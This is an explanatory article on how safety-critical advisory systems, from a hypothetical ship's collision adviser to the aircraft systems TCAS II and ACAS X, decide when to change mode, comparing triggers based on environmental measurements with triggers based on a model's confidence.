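# When a safety-critical advisory system should change mode: triggers based on model confidence and on the state of the environment

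## What is a mode switch, and what can trigger it?

An advisory system is a computer system that informs, warns or recommends while a person makes the decisions. Examples include the collision alarm on a ship's radar, the traffic warnings in an airliner's cockpit, and software that alerts a nurse when a patient is deteriorating. Many such systems have several modes. A mode is a setting that determines what the system displays or sounds, how urgently it does so, and who or what decides next. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) similarly describes a mode as a label for a group of configurations with its own distinct behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, alerting systems in modern airliners hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing to avoid interrupting the pilots.

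A trigger is the condition that makes a system leave one mode for another. A confidence trigger uses the model's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. An environmental-state trigger uses a measured or inferred condition of the world, such as range, altitude or a vital sign. Both kinds determine when a mode starts, how long it lasts and when it ends. Feigh and colleagues observe that research has concentrated on the start, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements have caused accidents.

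An advisory system on a ship can recommend a turn, but a person has to make it, so there is no automatic action to override. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), the code covers ships that, by contrast, can operate to a varying degree without human interaction, and crews are expected to be able to intervene or override.

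In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski propose four levels of automation for a warship's command centre. At ADVICE, the operator can see the machine's assessment by pressing a key. At CONSENT, the machine compares its assessment with the operator's and signals any difference. At VETO, it acts but alerts the operator, who can stop it, and at SYSTEM, it takes over the task. Only ADVICE and CONSENT are advisory, because they leave the decision with a person. This distinction matters for the evidence, since most of the direct comparisons between triggers come from systems that act.

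### A collision adviser on a ship's bridge

An invented example is a collision adviser on the bridge of a cargo ship. It tracks nearby vessels by radar and uses a machine-learning model to work out which manoeuvre would keep the ship clear of them. It has three modes, and in all of them the officer of the watch decides what to do. In routine mode, the adviser plots the traffic silently and gives details when the officer selects a vessel. In alert mode, it sounds a tone and marks the vessel concerned, but doesn't recommend a manoeuvre. In directive mode, it displays a single manoeuvre, such as a turn of 30 degrees to starboard, and the time by which to begin it.

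Routine and alert mode resemble equipment that ships have carried for decades. IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) require a radar plotting aid to give the observer a visual and audible warning when it predicts that a tracked vessel will come within a range and time the observer has chosen. Directive mode resembles the more recent *Navigation-GPT* (2025), which uses a language model to recommend manoeuvres. In one simulated case, another ship was overtaking at a distance of 0.43 nautical miles, with the closest approach 6.6 minutes away, and the system recommended a turn to port.

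The officer has limited time to choose. A turn that would leave a safe gap if made ten minutes before the closest approach may leave too small a gap if made at three minutes. The decision point is the moment by which somebody has to choose before options are lost. It comes before the danger, and how long before depends on how fast the ship can turn. De Greef and Arciszewski give naval cases in which a distance marks the decision point. The crew has to identify an approaching aircraft or ship before it reaches a certain range, and a weapon is useless inside its minimum range. A good trigger fires with enough lead time, which is the time between the switch and the decision point.

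### The switch as a rule

At regular intervals the adviser applies a rule of this form:

next mode = F(current mode, signal, threshold)

For an environmental-state trigger, suppose the designer chooses the following (the figures are illustrative):

- From routine to alert, when the predicted passing distance is below 1 nautical mile and the closest approach is less than 15 minutes away.
- From alert to directive, when the passing distance is still below 1 nautical mile and the closest approach is less than 6 minutes away.
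- Back to routine, when the other vessel has passed and the range is growing.

The rule includes the current mode because the condition for leaving a mode can differ from the condition for entering it. Engineers call a gap between the two thresholds hysteresis and use it to prevent chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth around a single value.

The signals in this rule come from geometry. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) gives the two usual measures of collision risk between vessels: the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA). Write r for the other vessel's position relative to the ship and v for its velocity relative to the ship. If both hold their course and speed, their separation after a time t is the length of r + vt. That length is smallest at

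TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

and DCPA is the length of r + vt at that moment.

Suppose the ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another vessel, 3.4 nautical miles to the east and 3.7 to the north, is heading west at 9 knots. The other vessel's velocity relative to the ship is 9 knots westward and 12 knots southward, so |v|² is 225 and r · v is −75. TCPA is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes, and DCPA is 0.5 nautical miles. The adviser stays in routine mode for now, but if neither vessel changes course or speed, it switches to alert after 5 minutes and to directive after 14.

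The rule needs limits on both distance and time. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a warning aid for navigators that flagged any vessel with a DCPA below 500 metres, with no limit on time. It flagged one vessel with a predicted passing distance of 226 metres whose closest approach was 101.6 minutes away. A small change of course by either ship before then would have invalidated the prediction. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a stricter test, which counts another ship as a threat only if the range is shrinking and the closest approach lies in the future, within a set look-ahead time and inside a set radius. The test is part of a system that takes avoiding action itself, but an advisory system could use it unchanged to decide when to warn.

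The international collision regulations do not set numerical thresholds. Terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, according to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). Under the IMO standard, the observer chooses the limits. TCPA and DCPA are also estimates, based on straight-line extrapolation. After three minutes of steady tracking, the standard allows a DCPA error of 0.5 to 0.7 nautical miles at 95% probability, depending on the test scenario. That is at least half of the 1-mile threshold in the example.

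A confidence trigger uses the same form of rule with a different signal. For the crossing vessel above, the model might give a probability of 0.82 to a turn to starboard, 0.08 to slowing down, 0.06 to holding course and 0.04 to a turn to port. The highest, 0.82, is its confidence in the manoeuvre it would recommend. A designer could set a threshold of 0.7 and have the adviser switch from routine to alert whenever confidence is lower, so that the officer judges the case personally.

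### Confidence describes the answer, environmental state describes the situation

Model confidence and environmental state are easy to confuse because a model can estimate both. If the adviser's model estimates a 90% chance of collision, that is an inference about the environment, so a trigger based on it is an environmental-state trigger. Confidence here means the probability that the recommended manoeuvre is the right one. A model can estimate that a collision is likely and still have low confidence in every manoeuvre that might avoid it.

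Each signal can therefore be high or low regardless of the other, which gives four combinations. The table applies the two example rules to each combination, starting from routine mode.

| Combination | Example | Confidence trigger | Environmental-state trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, calm | A tanker 8 miles off will pass well clear | Stays in routine | Stays in routine |
| Unsure, calm | Fishing boats 9 miles off keep changing course, and the model splits its probability between several manoeuvres | Switches to alert | Stays in routine |
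| Confident, dangerous | The crossing vessel is 5 minutes from its closest approach, and the model gives 0.95 to a starboard turn | Stays in routine | Has passed through alert to directive |
| Unsure, dangerous | The same vessel is 5 minutes away, but shallow water lies to starboard and no manoeuvre scores above 0.4 | Switches to alert, with no recommendation | Has passed through alert to directive, and displays a manoeuvre that is probably wrong |

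A rule that switches mode only when confidence is low fails when the model is confident and the situation is dangerous, because the adviser has a good answer but the rule does not trigger its display. Reversing the rule, so that high confidence leads to directive mode, does not help much. The adviser would then issue instructions about the distant tanker, and would stay in routine mode when the situation was dangerous and the model unsure. No confidence threshold can separate two situations in which the confidence is the same. The environmental-state trigger has a similar defect, because it fires at the same moment whether the recommended turn is sound or would put the ship aground.

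How much this matters in practice depends on how often the mixed cases occur. Dangerous situations are often unusual or crowded, and a model may well be less sure in them. If so, its confidence would give some information about danger. The practical importance also depends on whether the confidence score can be read as a probability. Researchers check the score's calibration (whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time) and its discrimination (whether right answers score higher than wrong ones).

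### Progress triggers and input-novelty monitors

Some triggers ask whether anything is changing. A progress trigger is an environmental-state trigger that reads whether recent actions have had an effect. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, built four of them, along with one confidence trigger, into a program that plays the video game *Doom*. A small, fast model takes every decision, and a slower reasoning model takes over for a while when any of the five triggers fires:

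- "Unsure": the fast model's highest probability stays below a threshold for three decisions in a row.
- "Stuck": the player has moved less than 48 map units in 5 seconds with no enemy in sight.
- "Blocked": the game could not carry out three of the last six commands.
- "Loop": at least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same command.
- "Novelty": the player has reached no new cell of the map in 15 seconds.

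Bailo's program acts on its own decisions, so a lack of progress is fairly easy to interpret. It is harder to interpret on the bridge. If the adviser has recommended a starboard turn three times and DCPA has not changed, the turn may be too small, the other vessel may be turning as well, or the officer may have seen the advice and rejected it. A progress trigger for an advisory system would need information about what the officer did with the advice before it could treat an unchanged situation as a failure.

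An input-novelty monitor measures how far the current inputs lie from the data on which the model was trained. (It is unrelated to Bailo's "novelty" trigger.) Suppose the adviser's model was trained on open-sea traffic and the ship enters a river full of tugs towing barges. The monitor would register the difference even if the water were calm and the model's confidence high. This trigger falls between the two main kinds, model confidence and the state of the environment, because it compares the environment with the model's training data. A high reading is a reason to doubt the confidence score, but it does not indicate danger in the water or assess any particular manoeuvre.

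### The operator as a third source of triggers

Research on triggers is older than machine-learning advisers and grew out of work on adaptive automation, in which a system shifts tasks between itself and a human operator while both are working. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) set out four methods for deciding when to shift tasks, based on critical events, measured workload, the pilot's physiology, and models of the pilot's performance. They added that hybrids might combine the advantages of several methods.

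*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, credits that work with the list of five methods that is now usual. De Greef and Arciszewski give nearly the same list. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, by Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014), adds the simplest method, in which the operator makes the switch. The table applies the five methods to the ship and gives the main weakness that these authors find in each.

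| Trigger | What it reads | On the bridge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A predefined event in the mission or the surroundings | A vessel comes within the 15-minute limit | Ignores how busy the operator is |
| Operator performance | Speed and accuracy of the operator's work | The officer takes longer to acknowledge alarms | Fires after performance has dropped, and a person who mostly monitors gives it little to measure |
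| Physiology | Heart rate, brain activity and similar signals | A headset registers low engagement | Intrusive, and varies between people and from day to day |
| Model of the operator | Workload or intentions as a model predicts them | Many vessels and radio calls imply overload | Can miss the operator's true workload |
| Hybrid | A combination of the above | A vessel is close and the officer is slow to respond | Little research on some combinations |

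"Critical events" is an older name for environmental-state triggers. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate them with AEGIS, the US Navy's ship-defence system, which had three modes. In manual mode, the operator controlled everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepared a missile in response to an event such as an enemy aircraft at a specified range, but the operator still pressed the fire button. In fully automated mode, which was meant for cases where no human could react in time, the system fired by itself.

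Triggers based on performance, physiology or operator models concern the person rather than the advice or the surroundings. Bailey and colleagues tested one such trigger on 40 students performing flight-like tasks. They computed an index of engagement from each student's brain signals every two seconds, and for half of the students this index switched a tracking task between automatic and manual control. Each of the other students was paired with one in the first group and received the same schedule of switches, regardless of their own brain signals. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, but students prone to complacency understood the situation better when their own signals drove the switching. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report in their review that other experiments with the same kind of control group did find a gain in performance. They nevertheless advised against brain-signal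 triggers in reactor control rooms for the time being, because the equipment is too intrusive, and they found no consensus on which trigger to use or when.

None of these lists includes the model's own confidence. It would fit best in the classification by Feigh and colleagues, who sort triggers by source into operator, system, environment, task or mission, and time or place. Confidence would count as a state of the system. The lists probably omit it because much of the automation of the time followed fixed rules and did not produce probabilities. For an advisory system, the operator's state is separate from both main signals, model confidence and the state of the environment. For example, a closest approach 6 minutes away and a confidence of 0.82 stay the same whether the officer is at the radar or busy on the radio with a pilot boat.

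## How do triggers based on the environment work, and when do they fail?

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which airliners have carried since 1990, is an advisory system with triggers based on the state of the environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it in a booklet on version 7.1. TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the units that also reply to air traffic control radar. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's range, altitude and approximate bearing. It works independently of air traffic controllers and is a last resort when they have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

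TCAS II has modes similar to those of the invented ship's adviser. Most of the time it only plots the traffic. In a traffic advisory (TA), a voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the display marks the aircraft concerned, so that the pilots can look for it and prepare to act. In a resolution advisory (RA), the system recommends a vertical manoeuvre, such as "Climb, climb". Pilots should not leave their assigned altitude because of a TA alone. They should follow an RA immediately, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. According to the FAA, a crew that does not respond to an RA takes on responsibility for safe separation. TCAS II is an advisory system because the pilots can refuse an RA.

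### Tau measures time instead of distance

The main trigger in TCAS II is tau, an estimate of the time left before two aircraft are at their closest:

range tau (seconds) = 3600 × range (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots)

Two airliners 8 nautical miles apart and flying head-on at a combined 600 knots will meet in 48 seconds. At a closing speed of 200 knots, they would take 144 seconds. A trigger at a fixed distance would therefore fire too late for the fast pair or needlessly early for the slow one. A trigger at a fixed tau, the distance divided by the closing speed, gives crews in both cases about the same time to react.

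Vertical tau applies the same calculation to height, dividing the altitude gap by the speed at which it is shrinking. TCAS II issues an advisory only when the other aircraft meets both a range condition and an altitude condition. An aircraft directly ahead that stays 5,000 feet higher does not trigger an advisory.

The TA and the RA have separate thresholds, and both change with altitude. The table gives the FAA's figures. The distance terms matter mainly when aircraft approach each other slowly.

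| Own altitude (feet) | Tau for a TA (seconds) | Tau for an RA (seconds) | Distance term, TA / RA (nautical miles) | Vertical separation an RA should achieve (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | No RA | 0.30 / none | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 300 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 350 |
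| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 400 |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 700 |

At 30,000 feet, the head-on pair would get a TA at about 8 nautical miles and an RA 13 seconds later, at 5.8. To choose the manoeuvre, TCAS II projects a climb and a descent and normally selects whichever gives the larger vertical gap at the closest point. It then picks the mildest version that achieves the required separation. The projection assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft that starts level and responds in this way moves about 710 feet in 35 seconds, which is more than the 600 feet required at that altitude.

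At the lowest setting that permits an RA, 15 seconds, the same response moves the aircraft only about 210 feet, short of the required 300. Two aircraft at exactly the same height would therefore not reach 300 feet of separation unless both manoeuvred. The designers accepted less protection at low altitude because aircraft routinely fly close together near airports, and longer warning times would produce many unnecessary advisories.

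### Slow closure defeats plain tau

Suppose one airliner is overtaking another with a closing speed of only 30 knots. At half a nautical mile, tau is still 60 seconds and neither advisory has appeared. Tau reaches the 48-second threshold for a TA at 0.4 nautical miles and the 35-second threshold for an RA at 0.29. If either aircraft turned towards the other at that distance, they could collide in far less than 35 seconds.

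The problem is worse when the aircraft are not on an exact collision course. Let m be the distance at which they will pass, v their relative speed and t the true time left. Their range is √(m² + v²t²), and the range is shrinking at v²t divided by the range. Dividing one by the other gives

tau = t + m² / (v²t)

Tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. If they fly at constant velocity, tau is smallest when t = m/v, where it equals 2m/v. Here t is the time left until their closest approach, m is the distance between them at that point, and v is their relative speed. If the relative speed is 60 knots and the aircraft will pass half a nautical mile apart, tau never drops below 60 seconds. A system that relied on plain tau, with an alert threshold below 60 seconds, would never give an advisory.

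TCAS II avoids this with a distance term, called DMOD, that changes the calculation to

modified tau = (range − DMOD² / range) / closing speed

When the range equals DMOD, modified tau is zero, so any aircraft still converging at that range meets the condition, however slowly it approaches. With the DMOD of 1.3 nautical miles used for TAs at 30,000 feet, the slow overtaking aircraft would trigger a TA at 1.5 nautical miles instead of 0.4. The range for the head-on pair's TA would grow only from 8.0 to 8.2 nautical miles. A fixed altitude threshold similarly accounts for slow vertical convergence. At 30,000 feet, a gap of less than 850 feet satisfies the altitude condition for a TA even if the gap is shrinking slowly or not at all.

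The formula also shows that tau exceeds the true time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) unless the aircraft are going to collide. For the crossing ships in the earlier example, TCPA was 20 minutes and tau would be 20.2. TCPA is more accurate, but it requires the full relative position and velocity. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that systems like TCAS have difficulty measuring bearing from radio replies, and that the errors persist from one measurement to the next. Tau requires only range and its rate of change, which TCAS II measures well.

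### Suppression near the ground

An aircraft that descends to avoid traffic can hit the ground, so TCAS II limits its advice at low altitude. Below 1,450 feet above ground, it stops recommending a faster descent. Below 1,100 feet it stops recommending any descent, and below about 1,000 feet it gives no resolution advisories. Traffic advisories continue, but they are not spoken below about 500 feet. Spoken alerts also stop while a windshear or ground-proximity warning is active.

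A midair collision over Washington in January 2025 showed the risk of this rule. An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a press release from the US accident investigator. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that the jet's TCAS worked as designed but did not issue an RA because of the altitude limits, and that the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. The investigators put much of the blame on airspace design and safety oversight, so the suppressed RA was only one of several problems.

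Lowering the limit would bring back the risk of steering aircraft towards the ground. NTSB's board presentation *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes another remedy, which leaves the jet's suppression altitudes unchanged. When investigators simulated the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a collision avoidance system for rotorcraft that is still in development, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 50%.

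### ACAS X replaces fixed thresholds with costs

TCAS II consists of a large number of if-then rules. Katz and colleagues report that changing any one of them can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of costs. In the versions that recommend climbs and descents, each entry represents a combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left before horizontal separation is lost. The entry gives the expected cost of every possible advisory, including no advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest expected cost.

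To fill the table, the designers assign a large cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also need a model of how likely each next state is, given random accelerations by the other aircraft and varying delays in the pilot's response. A program then starts from the moment of collision and works backwards in time. For a state s and an advisory a, it calculates

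cost(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost available in s′

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The designers do this once, before the system goes into service. In flight, ACAS X only has to look up the results, and because the sensors are imperfect it averages the costs over several possible current states, weighted by their probability.

A simplified example with invented penalties shows where the threshold comes from. Let p be the probability that another aircraft is on a collision course. Staying silent carries a penalty of 1,000 if it is and 0 if it isn't. An advisory carries a penalty of 50 if the danger is real, because the manoeuvre might fail, and 10 if it is a false alarm. The expected penalties are 1000p for silence and 50p + 10(1 − p) for the advisory, so the advisory's is lower when p exceeds about 1%. This threshold follows from the penalties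 the designers chose. If they raised the penalty for a false alarm to 20, the threshold would rise to about 2%.

The real table's boundaries would be awkward to write as rules. In a simplified case that Katz and colleagues plot, two aircraft are in level flight at almost the same altitude. At first, the best option is to wait until it is clearer whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. Very late in the encounter, the table also gives no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent could still prevent the collision.

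ACAS X is still an environmental-state trigger because its probabilities describe the aircraft rather than the advice. The EU (2025) now accepts ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1.

### Critical ranges and workload on a warship

A warship's command team may have dozens of aircraft and ships on its displays. It can miss a threat because it has too much to do, or because its attention is on something else. De Greef and Arciszewski designed different triggers for these two problems.

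Local aiding deals with one contact that the crew has overlooked or put off. It starts when only the minimum time needed to act remains. The designers usually convert that time into a range from the ship, so aiding starts, for example, if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by the time it comes within a certain distance. They intend local aiding as a safety net that should seldom be needed.

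Converting time to range reintroduces the weakness that tau was meant to remove. A contact 20 nautical miles away arrives in 144 seconds at 500 knots and in an hour at 20 knots. A fixed range is a reasonable substitute for time only if the designer sets it separately for each class of contact, or if the limit is itself a distance, such as the minimum range of a weapon.

Global aiding responds to the operator's overall workload by shifting work on many contacts to the machine. It starts with the work that the operator can give up with the least loss of awareness, and returns the work when the workload falls. The workload estimate is based partly on how often the operator's assessment of a contact differs from the machine's, and how long the operator takes to respond to signals about the differences. It also uses environmental measurements, namely the number of contacts and how many of them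 are hostile, suspect or unknown, as indirect evidence of the operator's workload.

De Greef and Arciszewski tested the workload estimates in two experiments. In the first, 18 students monitored simulated traffic with 9, 19 or 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload significantly higher at each step. Because the total number of contacts and the number of hostile ones increased together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

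The second experiment used eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy. In smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous contacts than conventional warfare scenarios, they reacted more slowly and left more contacts waiting, but they did not report a higher workload. One participant said he should have given the top rating for much of the time because he had not finished the work. The researchers concluded that the participants had kept their effort at a comfortable level by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk outside it. A trigger based on reported workload would not have detected this change.

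That analysis used only the runs without adaptive support. In the full experiment, performance was clearly better in runs with adaptive support, which was triggered mainly by the performance measures. Neither experiment tested the critical ranges on their own, so local aiding is a plausible design, but no direct evidence supports it. At the VETO and SYSTEM levels, the support also goes beyond advice.

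### Faulty or rejected sensor readings

A trigger based on the environment depends on its sensors, and it can go silent when it should warn or sound a false alarm. For example, the stall warning on the Airbus A330 uses the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Above a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The BEA, the French accident investigator, describes this sequence in its 2012 final report.

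The warning stopped because the aircraft's computers reject angle-of-attack readings when measured airspeed is below 60 knots, which left no valid angle to compare with the limit. At low speed there is too little airflow for the sensors to be reliable, so it makes sense to ignore them on a runway. By this stage the ice had cleared, but the air was meeting the probes at such a steep angle that the speed readings were extremely low. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed readings recovered and the warning started again, the reverse of what the crew needed. All 228 people on board died.

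The stall warning's silence was only one of the causes. The crew had already failed to respond to almost a minute of continuous warning, and the BEA also discussed training, startle and the lack of a visual sign of the stall. It recommended a review of how the stall warning should work when measured speeds are very low.

The design error was treating "no valid reading" as "no danger". A safer rule starts the warning when a valid reading exceeds the limit and stops it only when a valid reading falls back below it. If the reading becomes invalid in between, the warning continues, or the system alerts the crew that it can no longer detect a stall. Similarly, TCAS II monitors its own inputs, such as the aircraft's altitude reading, and alerts the pilots when it detects a failure.

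A second source of information also helps. TCAS II had used a switch on the landing gear to detect whether its own aircraft was on the ground, but the switch proved unreliable on some aircraft. Version 7.0 therefore added a radar altimeter check, which treats the aircraft as on the ground when a valid reading is below 50 feet.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A rule can respond only to conditions its designers included. TCAS II offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder because it cannot detect one. Other kinds of sensors can fill this gap. Katz and colleagues note that ACAS X can take data from airborne radar and from optical and infrared cameras, which can detect gliders and ultralights that carry no transponder.

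A hazard can also come from an unforeseen combination of familiar conditions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their RA. According to the FAA, encounters of this kind revealed a weakness in version 7.0 of TCAS II. The system could reverse an advisory from climb to descend, but its rules for doing so did not work properly when two aircraft close in height were both climbing or both descending and only one crew was following its RA.

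TCAS version 7.1 added a rule that recognises the chase and reverses the advisory. The standard for this version was approved in June 2008, six years after the collision. The system's performance also depends heavily on compliance. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS reduced the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and by about 62 when both had it and both crews followed their resolution advisories.

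Engineers can add situations to a list faster and with less harm by generating them from data than by waiting for accidents. Researchers built the encounter models behind ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. These models describe statistically how aircraft behave near one another, and a program can draw very large numbers of simulated encounters from them, including combinations of variables that no engineer wrote down. However, the simulated encounters can't test the effect of a factor that the models leave out.

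### Different situations with the same readings

A safe and a dangerous situation can produce identical readings, even when the sensors work perfectly and the hazard is on the list. Suppose an airliner is cruising at 31,000 feet and another is climbing towards it at 3,000 feet per minute. The second aircraft may be about to level off at 30,000 feet, as its controller has instructed, or it may keep climbing. Until it begins to level off, its altitude and vertical speed are the same in both cases.

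With a threshold of 35 seconds, the encounter meets the vertical condition for an RA when the gap is 1,750 feet. The climbing aircraft is then at 29,250 feet, and the system may issue an RA even though that aircraft would have levelled off a safe 1,000 feet below the other. If the aircraft were climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, vertical tau would still be 60 seconds when it levelled off, and the system would not issue an RA.

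The FAA reports that high vertical speeds cause a significant number of unnecessary RAs, and describes two remedies. Version 7.0 lets the system in a level aircraft delay the RA, which gives the other aircraft more time to show that it is levelling off. US guidance also asks pilots to slow to between 500 and 1,500 feet per minute for the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent. Most pilots don't follow this guidance, partly because airlines prefer to let the autopilot fly the more fuel-efficient profile.

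Delaying the trigger distinguishes an aircraft that is levelling off from one that is still climbing, but it leaves less time to respond. Slower climbs would also help, but they depend on people outside the system. If the trigger had the other aircraft's cleared altitude, it could distinguish an intended level-off from an intended climb, although the pilot could still overshoot. Exchanging planned routes would help in the same way at sea, because two ships with the same position, course and speed may plan different turns, and radar cannot show those plans.

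### Nuisance alerts

A nuisance alert is one that the rule correctly produces but the user does not need. Such alerts were an obstacle for collision avoidance from the beginning. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built systems that worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would sound so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

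TCAS II reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Its designers planned for up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles, the highest density they expected over the following 20 years. Katz and colleagues report that nuisance alerts became more common as traffic grew, especially near airports where some pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by eye. Two aircraft on parallel approaches can be close and converging slightly even when both are flying as planned.

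One remedy is to add a condition, such as the filter introduced in Version 7.0 that can prevent or end an RA when the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally. Version 7.0 also made the requirements for ending a TA stricter, because crews had been getting repeated TAs about the same aircraft, a form of chattering. Another remedy is to change the rule for a known operation. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, introduced standards for ACAS Xo, which adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts during parallel runway operations and when pilots are maintaining visual separation.

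Each of these changes also creates circumstances in which the system will fail to warn of a real threat. The horizontal filter, for instance, relies partly on bearing, the least accurate measurement. ACAS X makes the trade-off more explicit by assigning penalties to nuisance alerts and collisions in the same calculation. Somebody still has to choose those penalties, and no experiment can determine how many false alarms are worth one prevented collision.

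### When a learned model infers the state

TCAS II measures range by timing a radio reply. An advisory system on a ship might instead use a neural network to estimate range from camera images. Every error in the estimate would then become an error in the trigger.

The effect depends on the kind of error. If the network fails to detect a vessel, the trigger has no input, as with an aircraft that has no transponder. If the network reports a vessel that isn't there, the result is a false alarm. Errors in range are less obvious. If a network adds 1 nautical mile to every range in the 600-knot encounter, the trigger reaches its 48-second threshold at a true range of 7 nautical miles, with only 42 seconds left.

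If the network instead overestimates every range by 20%, and the system calculates closing speed from the same estimates, the closing speed is also 20% too high and the errors cancel out in plain tau. They don't cancel out in a slow encounter, where the distance term determines when the advisory appears. An advisory that should appear by 1.3 nautical miles might not appear until 1.08. A developer who tested only fast encounters would miss this delay.

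An independent measurement is the most direct protection against a wrong estimate. Many aircraft now broadcast their position from satellite navigation, but Katz and colleagues explain that a collision avoidance system must validate these broadcasts by querying the transponder before using them. A ship could similarly check the camera's range estimate against radar. Such checks work poorly if both estimates come from models trained on the same data, because both may be wrong at once. For the same reason, a model that both estimates the danger and recommends the manoeuvre is a poor check on itself. If it mistakes a tug and the barge it is towing for two separate vessels, it may judge the situation safe and recommend steering between them.

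The alternative is to pass the model's uncertainty on to the trigger, as ACAS X does with its weighted average over possible states. In the example with invented costs, an advisory had the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a collision course exceeded about 1%. If the true probability is 30% but the model gives 0.5%, the calculated cost is 5 for silence and about 10 for an advisory, so the trigger does not fire. This failure comes entirely from the model's low probability. A trigger that uses an inferred state in this way therefore needs calibrated probabilities, as a confidence trigger does.

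## How do triggers based on model confidence work?

A confidence trigger compares the model's confidence score with a threshold. Designers can obtain that score in several ways.

### Where the score comes from

Many models choose from a fixed list of answers, as the ship's adviser does with its four manoeuvres. Such a model computes a raw score for each answer and converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function:

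probability of answer k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score of answer k, and the sum runs over all the answers. Raw scores of 3.0 for a turn to starboard, 0.7 for slowing down, 0.4 for holding course and 0 for a turn to port give the earlier example's probabilities of 0.82, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. If training had doubled all four raw scores, the adviser would still recommend the starboard turn, but its confidence would rise from 0.82 to 0.98. The formula does not compare either figure with how often such turns are right.

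A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, and eight give 0.43. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests perplexity, which averages over the tokens, and mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

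Developers can also estimate a model's confidence from disagreement between answers. They can draw several answers from one model, group those with the same meaning and measure how far they differ, or run several separately trained models on the same case. Both methods multiply the computing time. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) rules out methods that need several runs per decision because its assistive device has to respond in real time.

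A developer can also ask a language model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which works even without access to the token probabilities. According to Piatrashyn and colleagues, none of these methods is consistently the best, because their ranking changes with the model, the data and the task.

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a single score. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes how KnowNo, a robot planner, uses it. The designers choose a success rate, run the model on examples with known answers, and set a threshold from the scores the right answers received. In a new case, the planner keeps every action that scores above the threshold. If exactly one action qualifies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

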